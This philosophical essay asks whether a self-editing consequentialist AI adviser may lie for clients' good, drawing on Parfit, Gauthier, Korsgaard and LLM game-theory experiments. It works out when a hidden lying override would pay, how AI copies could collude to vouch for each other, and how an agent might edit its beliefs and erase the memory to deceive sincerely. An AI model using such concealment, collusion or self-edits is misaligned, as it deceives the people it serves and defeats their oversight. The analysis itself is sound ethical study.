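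This is correct in principle, and Yudkowsky doesn't reject the consequentialism behind it. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* describes his rules as consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up". He replies that the same reasoner has to make the correction, and its reasoning about its own errors may be corrupted too. If the adviser thinks its false-alarm rate is 1% when it is really 5%, it will expect to gain about 2.7 units per lie and will go on lying, but it will actually lose an average of 1.8 units per lie.

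Statistical corrections have a similar weakness. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study companies that run many online experiments and use the same results both to choose changes and to measure their effects. They warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior (what the analyst assumes beforehand), and arguably more so when only the best-looking results are kept. In 10,000 simulated experiments in the paper's 2026 version, a simple correction removed the bias on average, but there the prior was correct by design. The adviser has no guarantee that its own prior is correct. If it assumes that benevolent lies are usually harmless, its correction will be too small.

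Yudkowsky also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics almost always argue for looser rules, which suggests bias, since unbiased mistakes should go in both directions. This is some evidence, but someone who starts with "never lie" can't make that rule any stricter, so even an unbiased person could only change it by loosening it.

Wiland's objection applies here too, since a faulty reasoner may also choose the wrong injunctions. Before adopting any injunction, an agent has to know which way it tends to err. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate how much their own gains harm others, and that would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They would need a rule to benefit themselves even when doing so seemed to harm the tribe. Likewise, an adviser that was too afraid of lying would need to lie *more* often than seemed right to it.

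The best evidence about whether an agent can trust its judgement that a lie is for the best comes from outside the decision. Yudkowsky advises people to ask, before they are tempted, whether they are wiser than their ethics. The adviser could follow this advice by estimating its false-alarm rate in advance and having other people check the result. If a lie then seems especially good at the bedside, the adviser should not revise the estimate for that reason, since its mistaken lies would also have seemed good.

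### What should a more accurate agent conclude?

The argument from error weakens as an agent becomes more accurate. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky says he would not extend his rule to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. If such an AI judged that it should push one person in front of a train to save five, after considering the effects on any humans who heard about it, he would not take this as a sign that something was wrong. He thinks a well-designed AI would have no tendency to be corrupted by power, because that tendency is a specific human adaptation. This may be too optimistic, since people could accidentally build a similar bias into an AI, for example by rewarding it for results that it can most easily get by lying.

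It is hard to know when an agent's judgement is accurate enough to trust. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a paradox: a sufficiently intelligent AI must be able to see that an injunction no longer applies to it, but an immature AI might reach the same conclusion by mistake. Yudkowsky suggests a rule that the AI may ignore once it has superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thinks this is probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overrate itself when a rule was inconvenient. But if the AI's judgement may be faulty, we cannot assume it would be free of that bias.

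Testing the adviser's judgement would be better than asking it to assess itself. The adviser could go through past cases in which reviewers are confident that the truth was best, and record whether it would have lied. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below the break-even point of 2.3%, it would need to choose the truth in about 130 such cases in a row. The reviewers can make mistakes too, especially about how a client would have fared if the adviser had lied. And 130 cases would be far too few to reveal a disaster that follows one lie in 300.

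If the adviser did establish that it was this accurate, its fallibility would no longer be a good reason never to lie. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and no hidden disasters, never lying would give up 70 units of benefit per 1,000 consultations, compared with 100 if the adviser's judgement were perfect. The adviser would need some other reason never to lie, such as what its clients would do if they knew that it sometimes lied.

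## Is a hidden override better than giving up lying altogether?

Even an adviser accurate enough to gain from its lies would lose some or all of that gain if other people could tell what it was doing. This is clearest when they can see everything.

### The stranded driver

In one of Parfit's cases, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. But he is transparent, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once home, he would be worse off if he paid her, so he wouldn't pay. He knows this and can't hide it from her, so she drives on and he spends the night in the desert.

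Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. He would first have to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. If the lift is worth 100 units to him and the reward would cost him 20, his unwillingness ever to give up the 20 leaves him 80 units worse off.

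This case is now often called Parfit's Hitchhiker. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests that such situations select for minds that can see an act as optimal even when it can bring no future benefit.

The man could be left in the desert even if he were unselfish. Suppose he is a consequentialist who gives all his spare money to a hospital, where it does more good than it would if the driver had it. Once he was home, he would break his promise to pay the driver and give the money to the hospital instead. A driver who could see this would have no more reason to stop for him than for an egoist.

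### Disguise

The man's problem is that he is transparent. If he could lie convincingly, he could promise the reward, get his lift and keep the money. Parfit therefore thinks it may be best for a self-interested person to seem trustworthy without being trustworthy, which is the selfish counterpart of a hidden override.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to show that honest people can do better than people in disguise. He distinguishes straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for themselves, from constrained maximizers, who keep fair agreements with others they recognise as constrained, even when they could gain by cheating. Parfit (2001) reports in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that when disguise was suggested, Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for it. They can hide their intentions some of the time, but they will sometimes give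 themselves away when they negotiate agreements.

Whether this answer works depends on how often they do. Suppose people meet in pairs, and each pair has a chance to cooperate. Exploiting a partner who cooperates is worth 1, and being exploited is worth 0. The other quantities are:

- c, what each person gets if both cooperate;
- n, what each gets if neither does, which is less than c;
- r, the proportion of the population who are constrained;
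- p, the chance that two constrained people who meet will recognise each other and cooperate;
- q, the chance that a disguised maximizer who meets a constrained person will manage to exploit them, which requires recognising that person while passing as constrained.

Everyone gets n by default. A constrained person gains c − n by cooperating with another constrained person, and loses n when a maximizer exploits them. Their expected payoff is therefore

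n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A disguised maximizer does better than n only by exploiting someone, so their expected payoff is

n + rq(1 − n).

Constrained people do better on average if

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for the losses of constrained people who are exploited, and it grows as constrained people become rarer. If c = 2/3, n = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than 11 times q. Even if almost everyone is constrained, p must be more than twice q.

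Gauthier's condition treats r as fixed, but people might change their dispositions when they see which does better. Suppose p is four times q and the payoffs are as before. Constrained people do better as long as they make up more than a third of the population. Below that, disguise does better, so more people adopt it, which increases its advantage. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that the model may apply only to a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers. The adviser might be in that position if its clients trust by habit, but not if it is one of many self-editing agents all making the same choice.

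Critics have also doubted that people could choose to constrain themselves in this way. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) notes that Gauthier does not explain how they could do it. A self-editing agent could do it by rewriting its decision rule, but it could also remove the blush that would give it away, which would raise q. If it wants to be trusted for its honesty, it has to make that honesty easier to recognise than other agents' pretence.

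### Whom does a consequentialist need to convince?

Gauthier's agents are self-interested, so each could gain at another's expense. Two consequentialists who agree about the facts and about what is good have no such conflict. If the stranded man's money would do more good at the hospital, a consequentialist driver who knew this would take him home without asking for a reward.

A consequentialist therefore needs trust mainly from people whose aims or beliefs differ from its own, such as the adviser's clients. The man in hospital may care more about knowing the truth than about recovering quickly. Even if he wants only to recover, he may doubt the adviser's prediction that the truth would set him back. Gauthier's payoffs don't fit this case exactly, because the adviser isn't trying to exploit the man, but he still has reason to want to know whether it would lie to him.

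In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson imagined a community of perfectly rational act-utilitarians, who judge every act by its own results and know this about one another. He argued that even among themselves, their statements would carry no information. A speaker would have reason to tell the truth only if the hearer was likely to believe it, and the hearer would have reason to believe it only if the speaker was likely to tell the truth. Because each expectation depends on the other, neither could arise. Promises would fail for a similar reason.

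David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He imagined two such utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The result is good if they press the same colour and bad if they don't. One sends a message saying that he has pressed red. Hodgson's argument implies that the other has no reason to press red too, which is absurd. Lewis accepted that rationality and utilitarianism don't by themselves imply that the message is true. But they are consistent with expecting people to tell the truth when true beliefs would be best. Once people expect this, utilitarians have good reason to fulfil the expectation.

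Lewis's reply works well for the buttons, where both people want the same result and a true belief helps them get it. It is less reassuring to a hearer who suspects that the speaker would prefer him to believe something false. Suppose 100 patients ask a case-by-case adviser whether a relative survived a crash. 80 of the relatives survived and 20 died, and the adviser lies about 15 of the deaths. It says "alive" 95 times and is right 80 of those times, so for patients who know these figures, hearing "alive" raises their confidence that the relative survived only from 80% to about 84%.

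If patients know about this policy, the good news barely reassures them, including the 80 for whom it is true. An adviser known never to lie could reassure those 80 completely. But a hidden override would reassure all 95 for as long as it stayed hidden.

So Hodgson's conclusion is too strong as a general claim about utilitarians, since the patients could still believe the adviser about the visiting hours. But something like it holds for the questions on which people most expect a benevolent lie.

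### The two surgeons

Clients might be wary of a consequentialist adviser even if it had never lied. Two equally skilled surgeons in a city short of transplant organs might both refuse to kill a patient to save several others. If one found the idea unthinkable and the other refused only because discovery would be likely and would do great harm, most people would probably want the first to operate on them.

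The first surgeon would have to abandon his moral outlook to kill a patient, whereas the second would only have to underestimate the risk of discovery. The second might kill even if he estimated that risk correctly, as in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case of the surgeon who can count on perfect secrecy. If patients can partly tell the two apart, the second surgeon has a consequentialist reason to become more like the first, since more patients would then come to him and he could do more good. He could remain a consequentialist about everything except killing patients.

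An agent that avoids lying only to protect its reputation is in a similar position. Its clients may reasonably wonder what it would do if its reputation were not at risk. A real constraint would remove this worry if clients could see it and the agent could not easily drop it. If the surgeon would give up his constraint once he found a good enough argument for killing someone, patients would have almost as much reason to avoid him as before.

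This argument doesn't show that a consequentialist should constrain all of its behavior. A constraint is worth adopting only if the extra trust does more good than the constraint prevents. People also look for things other than trust. If the second surgeon's patients survived more often, many people might choose him anyway, because the chance that he would kill a patient for organs is very small.

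### The price of discovery

Suppose clients can't tell an adviser with a hidden override from one that never lies, until something exposes it. An adviser with a 0.5% false-alarm rate gains 70 units per 1,000 consultations from its override. If clients discover the override, some stop coming and others stop confiding, at a total cost of 500 units. If d is the chance of discovery, the override is worth

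70 − 500d

compared with never lying. It pays only if d is less than 14%.

The adviser tells about 14 lies in those 1,000 consultations. If each lie has the same independent chance of exposing the override, that chance must be below about 1.1%. Many benevolent lies carry a much higher risk. The man in hospital will almost certainly learn that his brother is dead, and he will remember what the adviser told him. Unless he thinks the adviser was misinformed, he will know that it lied to him despite claiming never to lie. He may be grateful, but if he tells other clients the story, they will learn about the override too.

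The adviser would be safer if it told only lies that nobody could check, such as praise for a client's bad poems. But it would then find it harder to learn whether such lies did any good, and so harder to know whether its judgement was accurate enough to justify them.

A self-editing agent may also have copies. Suppose 100 copies of the adviser each handle 1,000 consultations, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of discovery. One adviser on its own would have little to fear, because its expected loss would be 1 unit and its gain 70. But the chance that at least one of the 100 is exposed is

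1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. If clients know that the advisers are copies, the exposure of one discredits all of them, at a cost of 100 × 500 = 50,000 units. The expected loss is then about 9,100 units, which exceeds the total gain of 7,000. For the override to pay, each copy's chance of discovery would have to be below about 0.15%.

The copies' chances of being exposed might not be independent. If a single leaked document would expose every copy and nothing else could expose any of them, the overall risk would still be 0.2%. But when copies tell different lies to different clients, each can be caught separately, so 18% seems closer.

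Discovery could also hurt advisers that never lie. Suppose only one of the 100 has an override, but clients would stop trusting all of them if they found out. The loss would still be 50,000 units, so the override would be worth having only if its chance of discovery was below 0.14%. A consequentialist adviser has to count the harm to the other 99, which a self-interested one could ignore.

In all these cases, clients trust the adviser fully until they have proof of a lie. In practice, vague suspicion alone could make the override a mistake. If it reduced the value of each consultation by 0.07 units, perhaps because people confided slightly less, the whole gain of 70 would disappear.

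The override does best when the adviser has no copies, its lies are hard to check, and nobody can read its rule. Giving up lying would then mean losing 70 units and might earn the adviser no extra trust, because clients could not tell that it had stopped. An honest adviser therefore has a reason to make its rule readable.

### Agents that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied what happens when agents can fully read each other's decision procedures. Their usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever one player does, the other scores more by defecting, so two self-interested players who can't make binding agreements both defect and get 1 point each.

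Now suppose each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's code as input and then makes the choice. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by replacing only their own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz and describes two programs that make cooperation possible.

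CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two CliqueBots get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch. CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text, so it would defect against a program that behaved identically but had one variable renamed.

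DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is less obvious, since each seems to need a proof about the other before there is anything to prove. Roughly, if there were a short enough proof that they both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so what it proved would be true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional statement, and a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then shows that the short proof exists.

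The other driver would have had good reason to take the stranded man home if she could have inspected a rule in him to pay on arrival and had known that he would still have it when they arrived. But if clients can read the adviser's code, a hidden override loses its main advantage, because they will find it unless they misread the code.

Agents that read each other's code may well misread it. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's code but analysed it so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. Language models offer a more practical way to read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as "approximate interpreters", which infer what an opponent's program means without proving anything about it.

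### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could read strategies. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the names of the strategies and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

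This second figure can be put into Gauthier's condition, though only as an illustration. Suppose every agent reads others correctly with probability a, whether they are constrained or disguised. Two constrained agents then recognise each other with probability p = a × a, and a disguised agent recognises a constrained one without being recognised itself with probability q = a × (1 − a). The ratio p/q is therefore a/(1 − a), which is about 5.3 for a = 0.84. That is above the threshold of 3 in the earlier example, which readers would pass at any accuracy over 75%. Newer models can probably read code more accurately, but they can probably also write code that is harder to read.

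Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Each pair of agents played ten matches in a row, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing, in both a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense.

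The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more than the others did, and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead. They exploited the cooperative agents moderately, but didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

This is mildly encouraging for honest agents, but it doesn't show that they will prevail. In a simulated population where the more successful types spread, the result depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, agents that maximised their score displaced both.

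Glass replaced code with ordinary English. Nine short documents each described a strategy for dividing 60 units, either by sharing them equally or by taking them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both the divider's and the recipient's documents and decided what the divider's strategy implied. Every strategy played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Two other models later judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them.

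A strategy called Mirror, which shared only with recipients that would share with it, came first with a score of 59.1. "Always share" scored 48.1 and "always take" scored 40.4. Both were weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Glass also ranked the strategies by how well they would serve a group of authors who cared only about everyone's total welfare and all submitted the same document. "Always share" came eighth out of nine because it gave the self-interested authors no reason to avoid strategies that exploited it.

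This result seems to count against an unconditional commitment to honesty mainly when the listener would use the truth to do harm, as Sidgwick's murderer would. "Always share" is a rule about giving things away, even to people who give nothing back, whereas most clients don't exploit an adviser by hearing the truth.

Glass's experiment couldn't test whether a hidden override would have done better. The model that made the decisions followed the same document that the other players' strategies took into account, so no agent could publish one rule and run another.

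The experiment does show that being read correctly can matter a lot. With Glass's payoffs, an agent gained about as much from receiving one share as it lost by giving five. An agent that shared with cooperators but looked like a taker could therefore lose far more from being misread than from sharing with the wrong recipient. An honest adviser has a similar problem if clients mistake it for a dishonest one.

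### Who does the reading?

Most agents are neither fully transparent nor fully opaque. Duclaux and colleagues model the cases in between by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. If the probabilities always identify the opponent, the agents are fully transparent. If the probabilities are the same for every opponent, they carry no information and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation could last in equilibrium and how much emerged when successful strategies spread.

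Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning about AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, because the systems' cooperation may be collusion against the people relying on them. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Being able to read each other then makes it easier for both to keep quiet.

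The 100 advisers could collude in the same way. Suppose they can read each other's rules but clients can't. Each could install an override and agree to vouch for the others' honesty as long as they vouched for its own. The others could easily spot any adviser that planned to expose them and refuse to vouch for it, which would make the overrides safer from exposure. Transparency benefits clients only if they can read the advisers' rules themselves, or have them read by someone who doesn't gain from keeping the secret.

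## May the agent deceive people for their own good?

Clients' distrust and the risk of discovery count against almost any lie. Even if neither matters in a particular case, because the adviser's override will stay hidden, the adviser must still ask whether a lie would benefit the person who hears it and whether the benefit would justify the lie. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, suggests that a paternalistic lie typically interferes with someone's autonomy, roughly her control over her own life, in order to benefit her.

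### What the adviser would have to know

A woman with advanced cancer asks the adviser whether she is going to get better. She is frightened, and the adviser believes she will probably die within a year. It considers telling her that the treatment usually works. To justify this, it would need an argument like the following:

1. She will be better off believing this than knowing the truth.
2. The adviser knows enough about what is good for her to judge that.
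3. No truthful answer, and no silence, would do her as much good.
4. The effects on other people, and on her later dealings with the adviser, do not outweigh her gain.
5. The adviser therefore ought to tell her the lie.

Premise 1 is more doubtful for her than for the man in hospital. He needed to stay calm while he recovered, and there was little he could do with the news of his brother's death. The woman has decisions to make, such as whether to stop a treatment that makes her sick or visit a sister she has quarrelled with. If the lie spares her 1 unit of distress a week for 40 weeks, she gains 40 units. But if there is an even chance that she would have used the truth to do something worth 100 units to her, she loses 50 units on average by not knowing it, and the lie leaves her worse off overall.

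Premise 2 is a problem because the adviser may never have heard of the sister. It could ask the woman what she would do if she had only a year left, but a frightened patient would guess why it was asking.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook, because people tend to compare a kind lie with a blunt truth. The adviser could instead ask how much she wants to know, tell her over several conversations, or explain truthfully that doctors can control most of the pain. If the lie is worth 20 units more than the blunt truth, but a careful conversation is worth 17 units more, then the lie is only 3 units better than the careful conversation. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* discusses a similar condition, under which researchers may deceive their subjects only if no equally effective honest method is feasible. It points out that even this may be too lenient, because if deception is bad in itself,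 we might prefer an honest method that is slightly less effective. Silence is rarely a good alternative once she has asked, because she will probably take a refusal to answer as bad news.

As for premise 4, her husband and nurses would have to keep up the story for months, so one lie would require many others.

### The best case for lying

The argument works better in other cases. In one of Stokke's examples, the police tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know his death was slow and painful. She has no decision to make that depends on the truth, and she may never find out. If they told her, she might imagine his last minutes for years. In another example, a man who fears his wife will attempt suicide tells her there are no sleeping pills in the house when there are.

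A consequentialist can ask how honesty would benefit either woman. Telling the widow the truth interferes in her life, since it causes her grief that the police can foresee. Deceiving people may harm them by undermining their autonomy, even if they never find out. A consequentialist can count that harm too, but Stokke doubts that it could be greater than the harm of a suicide. An agent that refuses to lie in such a case should have a reason that it could give to someone who cared about the woman.

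### Who knows what is good for her?

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so people who interfere in his private affairs will probably do so wrongly. Mill thought we may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide. The woman with cancer is more like the man at the risky bridge, since whether it is worse to spend her last year afraid or misinformed depends on what she cares about.

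The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, thinks consequentialists can't rely on this argument. Their view requires facts about what is good for people that others can discover. But then some people could become experts on those facts, and it would be surprising if each person were the leading expert on herself. Utilitarians may reply that people know best what pleases them. Korsgaard answers that people may know what pleases them now without knowing what will please them later or how to get it.

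This is a serious problem for an argument meant to restrain a very knowledgeable adviser. An adviser that had followed 1,000 patients through the same illness might predict the woman's distress better than she could. It would still know less about her sister than she did, but Mill's argument would weaken as the adviser learned more.

Korsgaard adds that consequentialists care only how bad a mistake is, so they have no grounds for preferring that people make their own. This is a little too strong, since a consequentialist can take into account that people often learn from their own mistakes, and that many would rather run their own lives badly than have others run them well. But a dying woman has little time to learn, and if she is frightened she may not much want to be in charge, so these considerations may not protect her from being deceived.

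### Treating someone as unable to agree

Korsgaard thinks the woman's right to the truth doesn't depend on how good a judge she is. She may decide what counts as a good life for her because the life is hers, just as citizens may vote whether or not they choose good rulers.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains how a lie violates this right, using Kant's example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this. The lender doesn't know what the man is really proposing, and if he found out and handed over the money anyway, he would be making a gift, not accepting a false promise. It makes no difference whether he would have been glad to give it. Korsgaard compares this to stealing someone's registration card and voting for the candidate she would have chosen, which still deprives her of her vote.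 A liar uses another person's reason as a tool, by working out which words will produce the result he wants.

Kant seems to have thought that lying was always wrong. Korsgaard allows some lies to deceivers, such as the murderer at the door. She also thinks we may lie to people for their own good, but only when we would be justified in using force on them for the same reason, as with small children or adults who are out of their minds. The adviser would presumably not restrain the woman to stop her from reading her medical records, so by this test it may not lie to her about what they contain. The husband's lie might be permissible, since he could perhaps also take the pills out of his wife's hand. The police officer's lie would not be permissible, because the widow is grieving but competent.

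Consequentialists can object that Korsgaard's test rules out too much. Taken literally, it forbids surprise parties, which depend on the guest's ignorance. Korsgaard can't reply that most guests would be happy to be surprised, because she has said that what people would have accepted doesn't matter. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues against Korsgaard and the philosopher Onora O'Neill that a lie to an innocent and generally competent person can sometimes respect that person's autonomy.

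Korsgaard considers a patient who tells her doctor, "Don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask." Korsgaard argues that this patient has agreed to remain uninformed, not to be deceived, and that if the patient later asks, she can't be sure of getting a true answer. That seems right, but reassurance may still comfort the patient even if she can't be sure it is true, and the doctor doesn't seem to wrong her by giving it.

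Thomas Hill, whom Stokke discusses, takes a position between Korsgaard's and the consequentialist's. He thinks people have a right to make important decisions about their own lives without others distorting their view of the options, but that preventing a major disaster can override this right. In his example, someone hides information from her roommate to stop her from going back to a bad boyfriend, which Hill thinks is wrong unless the reunion would be a disaster. His view would probably permit the lie about the pills and forbid the lie about the cancer, which is where many people would draw the line. But Hill leaves the threshold vague, and a consequentialist will ask why a benefit just short of preventing a disaster should not justify a lie.

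### Could the adviser defend the lie in public?

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers a test that doesn't depend on Kant. Someone considering a lie should ask whether they could justify it publicly to reasonable people, including those who might be deceived. Liars tend to think about their good motives, whereas people who discover they were lied to about something important feel, as Bok puts it, "unable to make choices for themselves". A doctor can't meet the test just by consulting other doctors, because they share the doctor's perspective on the lie. Bok's test applies to particular lies and practices of lying, so one can accept it without requiring moral theories to be public.

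To pass, the adviser would have to be able to tell a room full of patients, "If you are dying and frightened, I will tell you that the treatment usually works." Many of them would surely object. Fewer people might object if the police said they would spare widows the details.

A consequentialist can reply that an unpopular lie may still do good. But the test would still be useful evidence, because the people consulted know things about their own wishes that the liar doesn't. Psychologists have, in effect, asked thousands of people Bok's question.

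### Experiments on well-meant lies

*Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) tested whether such lies damage trust. In the first study, 121 people each received a message from a partner about whether a coin had landed on heads or tails, and had to guess the result. If they guessed correctly, the partner got $2 and they got nothing. If they guessed wrong, the partner got $1.75 and they got $1, so a partner who lied was giving up 25 cents to help them. Once participants had learned all this, they could either keep another dollar or pass it to the same partner. If they passed it, it became $3, and the partner could return half or keep everything. Of the participants whose partner had lied, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth.

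The honest partners in this study were also selfish, so participants may have been reacting to the selfishness. A later study of 312 people varied honesty and selfishness separately. About 47% trusted a partner who had been generous and about 25% trusted one who had been selfish, and whether the partner had lied made almost no difference.

Their last study is more relevant to an adviser. In it, 457 people learned that a partner had either lied four times to help others or told the truth four times when the truth left others worse off. Some participants then decided whether to pass money, as before. The others heard the partner claim that the amount of money in a jar was odd, or that it was even. They got $1.50 if they relied on a true claim, nothing if they relied on a false one, and $1 if they checked instead. The partner would gain most if they relied on a false claim.

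| Partner's record | Passed the money | Relied on the partner's word |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful lies | 57% | 37% |
| Unhelpful truths | 40% | 57% |

Participants were less willing to believe what the helpful liars said, even though these liars had shown that they would give up money for others. An adviser needs to be believed, so the right-hand column matters more to it. If an adviser were known for benevolent lying, its clients might become more confident that it cares about them but trust its answers less.

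In these games, everyone could agree that a dollar was better than nothing, but outside them a liar usually has to guess what the other person would want. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 participants, in which people appreciated lies that clearly benefited them but resented lies that relied on a guess about their interests. They doubted that the liars meant well, felt that their autonomy had been violated, and thought the liars had misjudged what they wanted. They objected even when the lie got them the outcome they preferred. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, participants in one of these studies judged false praise for a colleague's presentation less harshly if she had said that she preferred comfort to candour. Saying "I only meant to help" afterwards did not improve their view of the liar.

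Levine (2022) found in *Community standards of deception* that people think deception is ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they believe it prevents unnecessary harm. Chicago Booth, Levine's business school, quotes a participant who imagined asking whether they looked all right for a night out. They would want the truth at home, where they could still change clothes, but not at the bar, where honest criticism would only ruin the evening. Levine says that liars often approve of lies that the people they deceive do not, but that the two sides largely agree when the harm is clearly unnecessary.

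These results support the police officer's lie much better than the adviser's, because the widow can no longer act on the truth, while the woman with cancer still can. But participants mostly judged imagined situations or small payments, and a dying patient may feel differently.

### Is approval the same as consent?

Suppose 80 out of 100 patients approve of comforting lies about a prognosis. That doesn't give an adviser permission to lie to the other 20, and it doesn't clearly give permission to lie to the 80 either. Most people approve of operations that save lives, but a surgeon still has to get each patient's consent. Someone can also approve of lies that prevent unnecessary harm without trusting this adviser to recognise them.

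Gratitude afterwards isn't consent either, because it comes too late to authorise the lie. The adviser will also hear it only from people who have found out. When a person can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient, it may be reasonable to act on what they would probably have wanted. But the adviser can often ask a patient early on how much she wants to know. *When Is It OK to Tell a Well-Meaning Lie?* (Greenberg, Levine and Lupoli, 2018) likewise advises people to check what others need from them. If the adviser avoids asking because the patient might say she wants the truth, it can't claim to be acting on her wishes.

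Approval is still good evidence about premises 1 and 2, and a consequentialist may think the adviser needs nothing more. For Korsgaard, even perfect evidence would not give the woman a say in the decision.

### Why mistakes about a deceived person persist

If the adviser tells the woman the truth, she can correct its view of what she wants by saying that she is glad to know or that she wishes it had kept quiet. If it lies and she seems relieved, it learns only that she believed the lie, because she would be just as relieved if she were someone who would have wanted the truth.

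Suppose the adviser tells 100 patients a comforting lie, and 60 of them would have preferred the truth. Ten patients find out, and the six of them who would have preferred the truth complain. The other 94 seem content, so the adviser may conclude that it judged 94% of the patients correctly, when the real figure is 40%. It could get a better estimate by looking only at the ten who found out, six of whom objected. But the better it is at lying, the fewer patients will find out, and if none do, it will have no cases to estimate from.

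What the woman says later won't correct the mistake. If she tells the adviser that she would rather wait until next year to see her sister, the adviser may use that preference to plan her care, even though she has it only because she expects to be alive next year. A conscientious adviser could repeat this mistake for years, growing more confident as it recorded more contented patients.

The harm done by truthful answers is much easier to see than the harm done by lies. Korsgaard describes a physician who told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself. The physician felt that she had been "burned" and resolved not to tell patients such things again. Korsgaard objects that the patient may have had good reasons for his choice, and that the physician's disagreement didn't show he was incompetent to make it. The physician's evidence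 was also one-sided. She heard about the suicide, but no one would have told her about a patient who died without making peace with his sister because his doctor had lied to him.

The adviser could reduce this problem by asking patients about their wishes before it has any bad news, or by studying how patients fare when other doctors tell them the truth. It could also prefer lies that the patient will soon discover. The man in hospital will learn about his brother within weeks and can then say whether he minded the lie, whereas the woman may find out only when she is too ill to act on the truth or to tell the adviser that it was wrong.

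### Believing the falsehood first

A self-editing agent might try to get around the prohibition on lying by changing its own beliefs. Suppose that at noon the adviser believes the woman will die within a year. It edits itself to believe that the treatment usually works, and erases its memory of the edit. At one o'clock she asks whether she will get better, and it sincerely tells her that she probably will.

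As with the adviser that erased its consequentialism, the edit was deceptive because the adviser meant it to give her a false belief, even though the later statement is not a lie. If a doctor gives a nurse a false report so that she will reassure a patient, the nurse is sincere and the doctor is responsible for the deception. The adviser used its later self in the same way that the doctor uses the nurse.

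Erasing the memory doesn't cancel this responsibility. A man who gets drunk knowing he will have to drive home is responsible for the crash, even if he was too drunk by then to understand the danger. The adviser at one o'clock may be blameless in the sense that it can't know anything is wrong, but the choice it made at noon was deliberate and fully informed. The woman still has no more chance to decide what to do with her last year than if the adviser had lied to her.

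She may even be worse off, since the adviser, like Yudkowsky's self-deceivers, can no longer watch for trouble. If she asks whether to sell her house to pay for another round of treatment, it may encourage her to. It may also dismiss new symptoms that don't fit its belief, and it can't tell her the truth if she later asks for it.

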